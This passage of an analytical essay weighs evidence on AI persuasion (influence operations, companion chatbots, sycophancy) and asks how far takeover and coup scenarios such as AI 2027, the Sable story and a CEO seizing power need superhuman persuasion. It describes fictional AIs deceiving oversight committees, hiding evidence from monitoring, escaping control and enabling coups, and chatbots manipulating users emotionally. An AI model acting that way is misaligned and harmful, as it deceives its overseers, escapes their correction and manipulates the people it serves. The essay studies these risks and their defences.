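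### Influence operations that nobody sees

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than campaigns, but Tadepalli finds them no more successful at persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

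However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. An agency that wanted to stay hidden could run a freely available model on its own computers, and even small models can be made persuasive. The first report also covers models that are now far out of date.

The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment shows that persuasion can go on for months without its targets knowing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studies the tactics of the experiment's AI accounts, which argued with users until the experiment became public. Tadepalli mentions a case closer to ordinary lobbying. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed any minds, and he may well be right, but he bases this on how unconvincing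 the posts look to him and cites no measurement of their effect.

Failure to find hidden influence has to count as some evidence against it, because otherwise a believer could explain away any such failure. An operation that changed millions of votes or opinions would show up in surveys even if nobody could tell who was behind it, although a small one aimed at a single committee or town might not.

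### Repeating the message

One conversation's effect fades, but a persuader can come back before it is gone. Suppose that each conversation moves a person 10 points and, as in the 2024 US election experiment, about a third of any shift is left after a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation approaches

10 × (1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + …) = 15 points

If a shift in opinion fades at a steady rate, about 76% of it is left after a week. Weekly conversations that each added 10 points would then push the total shift towards 10 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 42 points. On these assumptions, an AI that was only as persuasive as a human in each conversation could shift opinion far more than a human who had just one conversation.

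The assumption that every conversation works as well as the first is doubtful. The chatbot will run out of new facts, and the listener's opinion will have less room to shift. People can also learn to distrust the chatbot, as they did with Claude in the quiz experiment after catching it giving a bad argument. If each weekly conversation added only half as much as the one before, the total shift would stay below about 13 points.

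In Kalla's eight-week study, the stealth chatbot had plenty of time to repeat its message, but the total effect was still tiny. This is strong evidence that a chatbot that addresses its subject only when users bring it up won't gain much political influence in two months. It is weaker evidence about the effect if people discussed the policy every week, because most participants may never have discussed it. A chatbot could raise the subject itself, but a user who wants a recipe and keeps getting remarks about tariffs will probably notice or switch to another chatbot.

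The greater worry in the 虎嗅网 commentary is a future in which one AI handles a person's searches, shopping and political news. Even a small effect on each choice could then give the AI's owner great power, because the AI would influence so many choices. The commentary also notes that people have had similar fears about every new medium and usually overestimated its effects. Repetition seems more likely to be worthwhile in commerce than in politics. A customer who buys something every week gives the chatbot a new decision to influence each time, and the seller earns money from each sale even if the customer's opinions never change.

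### Trusted advisers

People may also be persuaded by an AI because they see little point in arguing with it. Tomaino found that participants argued back less when they believed they were talking to a chatbot, and attributed this to their beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Because they argued less, participants had fewer objections of their own in mind when they decided what to think.

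Other research suggests that people are also less wary of arguments from AI. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that people see chatbots as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so resist opposing views less. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports a similar Stanford finding that people were more open to an opposing argument if they thought an AI had written it.

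This trust could give an AI influence that a human with the same arguments wouldn't have, but the trust depends partly on what people know about the AI's instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and a chatbot that argued for a set position. Labeling the text as AI-generated made little difference, but the chatbot became less persuasive when people saw its instructions, which included an order to hide its goal.

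*Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, found that telling people an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's persuasive effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. The two findings are compatible if people mind concealment more than persuasion. People can still trust an adviser who openly argues for something, but they may lose that trust if they learn the adviser had secret instructions. That would make stealth persuasion risky for a company in the long term, because a single leaked set of instructions could make users suspicious of everything its chatbot tells them.

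A dishonest adviser has more advantages when giving personal advice than when discussing politics. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, warn that people who take practical and personal questions to a chatbot become vulnerable to hidden steering. Somebody who asks whether to leave a job or lend money to a cousin has raised the subject themselves, wants an answer and may have nobody else to ask. Kalla's chatbot rarely had those advantages. Trust in a chatbot would matter differently if a president or a general were asking, since the AI would then need to persuade only one person.

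### Companions, dependence and delusions

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and companies earn more if these users keep talking to it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research showing that companion chatbots can prolong conversations by making emotional appeals when users try to say goodbye. It also cites a finding that users see some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help. Staying another ten minutes is a small concession, but it benefits the company more than the user, and someone who stays every night may lose a lot of sleep.

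It is harder to establish whether heavy use makes people dependent. In a four-week experiment in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long they used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

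In the most serious reports, users came to believe over weeks of conversation that they had made a world-changing discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious and in love with them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. If a chatbot praises a user's strange idea, the user may return with a stranger one, and neither checks whether it is true. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

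That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At this scale, a system can be harmless to almost everyone and still affect a very large number of people. The figures don't show how many of these users ChatGPT had harmed, though, because people with psychosis use chatbots too.

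Nobody set out to give these users delusions or gained power from them, whereas somebody chooses the goal of a campaign's chatbot or a hidden advertisement and profits if it works. A user who gives up a job to work on an imaginary discovery has acted against their own interest under an AI's influence, which is close to the wording of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the prediction compares how well AI and trained humans achieve such a result when it is their goal, and here the AI had no such goal. The emotional appeals at goodbye fall in between, since a company may reward its chatbot for long conversations without asking it to use emotional appeals.

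Most influence that nobody directs is much milder. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbot to persuade them. Such shifts aren't necessarily bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbots' effect on people's views with that of deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss a policy before giving their opinion. Both moved views in the same direction.

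A chatbot that remembers its users might instead tell them what they want to hear. Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. The difference came from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate. It is unclear whether this hardens users' views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those opinions had no detectable effect.

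Whoever controls a companion chatbot could try to use its users' attachment to win votes or money. Those users already talk to it every day about their own lives, so the low reply rates that limit campaign texts wouldn't be a problem. Kalla's experiment provides little evidence of how well this would work, because its participants got their chatbot from a researcher and could stop using it after eight weeks without losing a companion.

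## How far takeover and power-concentration scenarios need superhuman persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be easier to control if it can't greatly surpass humans at persuasion and forecasting. How reassuring that is depends on whether the feared disasters require those abilities. Writers have described two kinds in detail. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. In power concentration, a person or small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check.

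### AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which does much of the design work for the next. The scenario has two endings. In the one that leads to takeover, a few groups of people make decisions that favour the AI.

A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, although safety researchers suspect it of sabotaging their work. Humans make most of the case for continuing, arguing that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The vote would have gone the other way if two members of the majority had changed sides.

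The same committee later gives more autonomy to Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, which can read the company's internal messages. Agent-5 has a good idea of what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. The scenario calls this an easy persuasion task because the committee had decided months earlier that things were probably fine. The American and Chinese armies already fear each other, and Agent-5 then convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs in Beijing make the same argument about the United States.

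The public has little influence on these decisions. Most Americans in the scenario support talks with China about a pause, but the president decides to continue development. People come to trust the AI later, once it has brought growth and new medicines. By 2030 it controls enough robots and weapons to overpower everyone, so it no longer needs to persuade anybody.

The AI Futures Project thinks its scenario would still work if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, and says it isn't claiming that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. This seems right about charm and argument, but the scenario also relies on abilities a typical lobbyist lacks, such as hiding evidence from a company's monitoring systems and designing better weapons than anyone else. Lobbyists also usually face other lobbyists, whereas in the scenario most senior officials come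 to rely on the same AI. The scenario can do without superhuman persuasion only because the AI is superhuman at so much else and has no equally good rival advising the other side.

Much of Agent-5's authority comes from its usefulness. Earlier in the AI Futures Project's scenario, staff are reluctant to defer to Agent-3's advice, but they defer more as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Even two hundred good recommendations about budgets would be little evidence that an AI will give honest advice on shutting it down. But officials act in their own interest each time they follow good advice, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their interest doesn't rule out an AI gaining authority this way.

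### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everybody. The book's middle chapters, summarised in SuperSummary's study guide, tell the story of an AI called Sable.

Sable escapes its developer's control by technical means, without talking anyone into releasing it. It then spends several months working through people, befriending some who are isolated, swindling others, influencing lobbyists and bribing researchers. But it also steals money, breaks into computers and earns wages as a remote worker under false identities, so it rarely depends on changing anyone's mind. After Sable engineers a pandemic, the survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to replace dead workers. Resistance to automation disappears because people have no good alternative.

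Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider even this phase essential. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Sable could have gone almost directly from its first test to superintelligence, skipping the months of influencing people, but they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. *Resources for Part II* adds that the scenario isn't a prediction and that many paths lead to the same end. According to *Why did you pick this setup?*, they chose this path arbitrarily.

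Showing that one step wouldn't work therefore does little to weaken the argument if the other paths are independent. With five independent paths, each with a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. If all five depended on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 20% chance of being true, the chance of any path succeeding could be no higher than 20%. The paths in the book do seem to share an assumption, that an AI can become far better than humans at planning and technology. Removing persuasion makes the story depend more on that assumption, especially on the fictional superintelligence's ability to develop molecular factories in about a week.

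Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to playing chess against Stockfish, a program no human can beat. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example but deny that much of the world is like chess. Their argument is strongest where Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, has to steer people. It has little bearing on whether Sable could invent better machines.

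### Seizing power with AI labour

Persuasion matters less in the 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. If AI systems can do the same work and are loyal to one leader, that leader has to win over fewer people. The report counts persuasion among the abilities that could help, but its central argument would hold even if AI were no more persuasive than an average officer.

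Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has an independent 90% chance of going along. All 20 will do so only 12% of the time. A gifted persuader who raised each officer's chance to 95% would raise the total to 36%. Replacing 15 of the officers with obedient machines would raise it to 59%, with no persuasion at all. (Real officers watch one another and tend to join or refuse together, so these figures only illustrate the effect of needing fewer people.)

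The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, October 2025) draws heavily on the Forethought report. In this scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to himself. To do so, he needs an AI that doesn't refuse requests and a few submissive employees. The scenario describes him as essentially winning at that point, although the AI has not yet persuaded the public of anything.

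The AI then exaggerates the risks to talk members of an oversight committee out of seeking more power. It writes the chief executive's speeches, favours him on social media and helps to create a personality cult, and one of his allies wins the presidency. The story as written depends on this persuasion, but Kastner says an earlier version had a military coup instead. He changed it because he thought an AI that could control robots well enough to defeat an army could probably find a gentler method. If persuasion failed, the chief executive could presumably still use the robots to take power by force.

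Readers of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on LessWrong disagreed about how much political skill subtle manipulation would take. One doubted that it could multiply the chief executive's odds of taking power by more than ten. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 1% chance to about 9%, while reaching 50% would require multiplying them by 99. The reader pointed out that TikTok, which also controlled what many people saw, had never been able to put a candidate friendly to Beijing in power.

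Another reader replied that AI 2027 describes Agent-5 as having political skill far above the human level, and the doubter then found the story more plausible. Kastner tentatively thinks an AI with only the skill of a top human politician might succeed if it also knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The evidence on mass influence favours the doubter, since chatbots reach few people who are willing to listen to them about politics. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows AI to equal top humans, so it doesn't rule out Kastner's scenario.

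### Where persuasion is necessary

The table classifies persuasion by AI at each stage. "Necessary" means that the stage as written would fail without AI persuasion, even if ordinary persuasive skill would be enough.

| Scenario and stage | Persuasion by AI | What else could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: the company keeps using Agent-4 | Helpful | Human executives' arguments, fear of China |
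| AI 2027: officials give Agent-5 more authority | Necessary, at about a lobbyist's level | Little, until it controls enough robots |
| AI 2027: the final takeover | Irrelevant | Robots and weapons |
| Sable: escape | Irrelevant | Technical skill |
| Sable: gathering helpers and resources | Helpful | Theft, hacking, wages |
| Sable: superintelligence | Irrelevant | New technology |
| Chief executive: making the AI loyal | Irrelevant | His access and authority |
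| Chief executive: rise to national power | Necessary, at top human level or above | A military coup |
| Forethought report: a coup with AI labour | Helpful | Loyal AI systems in place of staff and soldiers |

The substitutes for persuasion have weaknesses too. Money works on people who would reject every argument, and an AI that can do skilled work can earn it honestly. But paid helpers can ask questions or go to the police, and large payments attract attention from banks. Hacking gets an AI access without anyone's consent, but defenders can fix the flaw it used and use AI to look for others.

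Control of automated forces and workforces is the most complete substitute for persuasion, because obedient machines don't need to be persuaded. It also takes the longest to get. People first have to pay for the robots, build the factories and put the AI in charge, and they can still refuse at that stage. In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because humans could probably still turn it off. An AI that can't yet run the economy without people therefore has to get them to hand over authority willingly, either by convincing them that it is safe or by being useful enough that they choose to.

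### A few well-placed people

The LessWrong post that compared a patient AI with Lenin argues that modest persuasive skill could be enough if the AI used it on the right people. The obvious targets are the leaders of AI companies, who expect AI to turn out well and, like most people, are biased in favour of things they helped create. An AI would only have to reinforce what such a leader already hoped. Control of the company would then give the AI far more power than thousands of ordinary followers could.

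Persuasion needs willing listeners, but this is a smaller obstacle in these scenarios than in an election. In Kalla's experiment, one open conversation moved people far more than eight weeks of hidden hints did. Most voters never begin such a conversation, but the head of an AI company may consult the company's system every day. In Kastner's scenario, an AI that is loyal to the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will later betray him. The disloyal AI would need to deceive only one man, who badly wants to believe it.

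However, an experiment's average effect doesn't show that an AI can persuade a particular person. One LessWrong reader of Kastner's scenario objected that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups but apparently none on getting chosen individuals to do specific things. An AI with a 2% chance of winning over each person can expect about 20 followers from 1,000 people, but its chance of winning over three particular people is 8 in a million. Even with a 50% chance for each, its chance of getting all three is only one in eight.

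A leader would also have to stay convinced. In the contest with debaters, AI's effect mostly faded within months. An AI adviser that talks to the leader every day can renew the effect, but it has more chances to lose the leader's trust with a bad argument, as Claude did in the quiz experiment. A chief executive also has colleagues who can point out bad arguments.

Institutions make persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree. Suppose a committee of ten needs six votes, and the AI has an independent 30% chance of persuading each member who is opposed. If all ten start out opposed, the AI wins about 5% of the time. If five already agree with it, it needs only one more and wins 83% of the time. To do as well against ten opponents, it would need about a 70% chance with each. A persuader with a sympathetic audience can therefore match a much more skilled one facing a hostile audience.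 This helps explain why the AI 2027 scenario requires only a lobbyist's skill.

Requiring more institutions to agree also helps. If a company, a legislature, a court and an army each had the same 83% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four would agree is 48%. But this assumes they judge independently. If all four rely on reports from the same AI, one successful deception may persuade them all. In Kastner's scenario, rival companies insist on using their own AIs to check OpenBrain's. This is the right kind of safeguard, but it fails because OpenBrain's system is much more capable and can deceive the auditors' tools. A limit on persuasion wouldn't prevent this failure, because it is technical.

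The post also reports a friend's objection that power resembles an efficient market, because when somebody finds a new way to gain it, others notice and respond. Dictators have risen to power anyway, as the post points out, but rarely. An AI company might still be an easier target than a state, because one person can have great authority there and few outsiders can see what the AI is doing.

### How much foresight the scenarios need

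Agent-5 has to predict how a committee will react to evidence, which is a different task from forecasting an election. It has the members' messages and months of their earlier decisions, and it controls much of what they will see, so it can test small requests before making large ones. A careful human assistant with the same access could probably predict many of the committee's decisions. The limit that Narayanan and Kapoor propose for geopolitical forecasting may have little bearing on such cases.

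Foresight matters more if an AI has to keep a plot secret for years. If the plot takes 100 independent covert steps, each with a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the AI will get through all of them only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. If people's reactions are too random for an AI to predict that reliably, it will have to take fewer risks or wait until discovery no longer matters. In AI 2027, Agent-5 does both, since it mostly follows the rules and gains power by being useful.

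The scenarios also allow for mistakes. In AI 2027, researchers catch Agent-4 behaving suspiciously, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. The AI still wins because the evidence is circumstantial and the committee fears losing to China. This outcome depends on people discounting a warning, which requires much less foresight from the AI than preventing every warning.

Sable's pandemic seems to need more foresight. SuperSummary describes a chain of coincidences, including a distracted security monitor, that lets the outbreak spread. An AI could hardly count on each of them, though it could try more than once or choose another plan. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario also depends on timing, because his AI releases news of his growing power when the public is least likely to object. The coup report's scenario needs the least foresight about people, since a leader with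 loyal machines has fewer human reactions to predict.

### If the limits hold

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, scenarios in which an AI has only words and plans lose the most plausibility. An AI limited to a text conversation probably couldn't talk a well-trained guard into betraying their country. A chief executive with little public support probably couldn't become a dictator through speeches and slightly biased social media. Plots that require hundreds of correct guesses about people would probably fail too.

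Ordinary defences would then matter more. According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor want to audit AI systems before release, monitor them in use and give each only the access it needs (least privilege). They would also strengthen the places where attacks arrive. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message however well an AI has written it. A rule that two officials must both approve a transfer also remains a real obstacle if AI can't talk people out of using it.

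The AI Futures Project replies that these measures suit weak opponents. It compares an advanced AI to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which can get past a good password by means unrelated to passwords. Against such an opponent, it says, a government also has to make sure its agents are loyal, which for AI means giving systems the right goals from the start.

The comparison partly supports both sides. Mossad's officers persuade and forecast at human level, so an organisation can be very dangerous without exceeding that level. But even the best intelligence services fail often, and governments survive their operations. If persuasion and forecasting can't go far beyond human level, a hostile AI would resemble a very large intelligence service more than an invincible chess player, unless it also had far better technology.

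Ordinary defences look especially promising against a human who wants to misuse AI. Kastner thinks governments could prevent his scenario more easily than they could prevent an AI from acquiring bad goals of its own. He recommends early transparency about what AI companies are doing and tamper-proof oversight of all their employees. He says a more mature company would also have limited the chief executive to the access the job required. These measures would work whether or not AI becomes superhumanly persuasive, provided they are in place before one person controls the monitoring.

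Near-human limits on forecasting and persuasion would hardly affect a coup carried out with loyal AI labour, because such a coup does not need other people's consent. They also would not affect the fast version of Sable's story. *Resources for Chapter 6* bases the book's general case on how hard it would be to contain or keep up with a superintelligence, and on the technologies it might develop. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that case on grounds other than these limits, mainly that progress will be slower and control easier than the book assumes.

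The limits would also do little to stop people from gradually giving AI authority because it does good work. An AI with the persuasive skill of an ordinary consultant could end up running a ministry if its advice kept being right and checking it kept taking time. Officials could keep control by having people or rival systems check the important decisions, but they would have to keep up those checks for years while the AI seemed to give no cause for worry.
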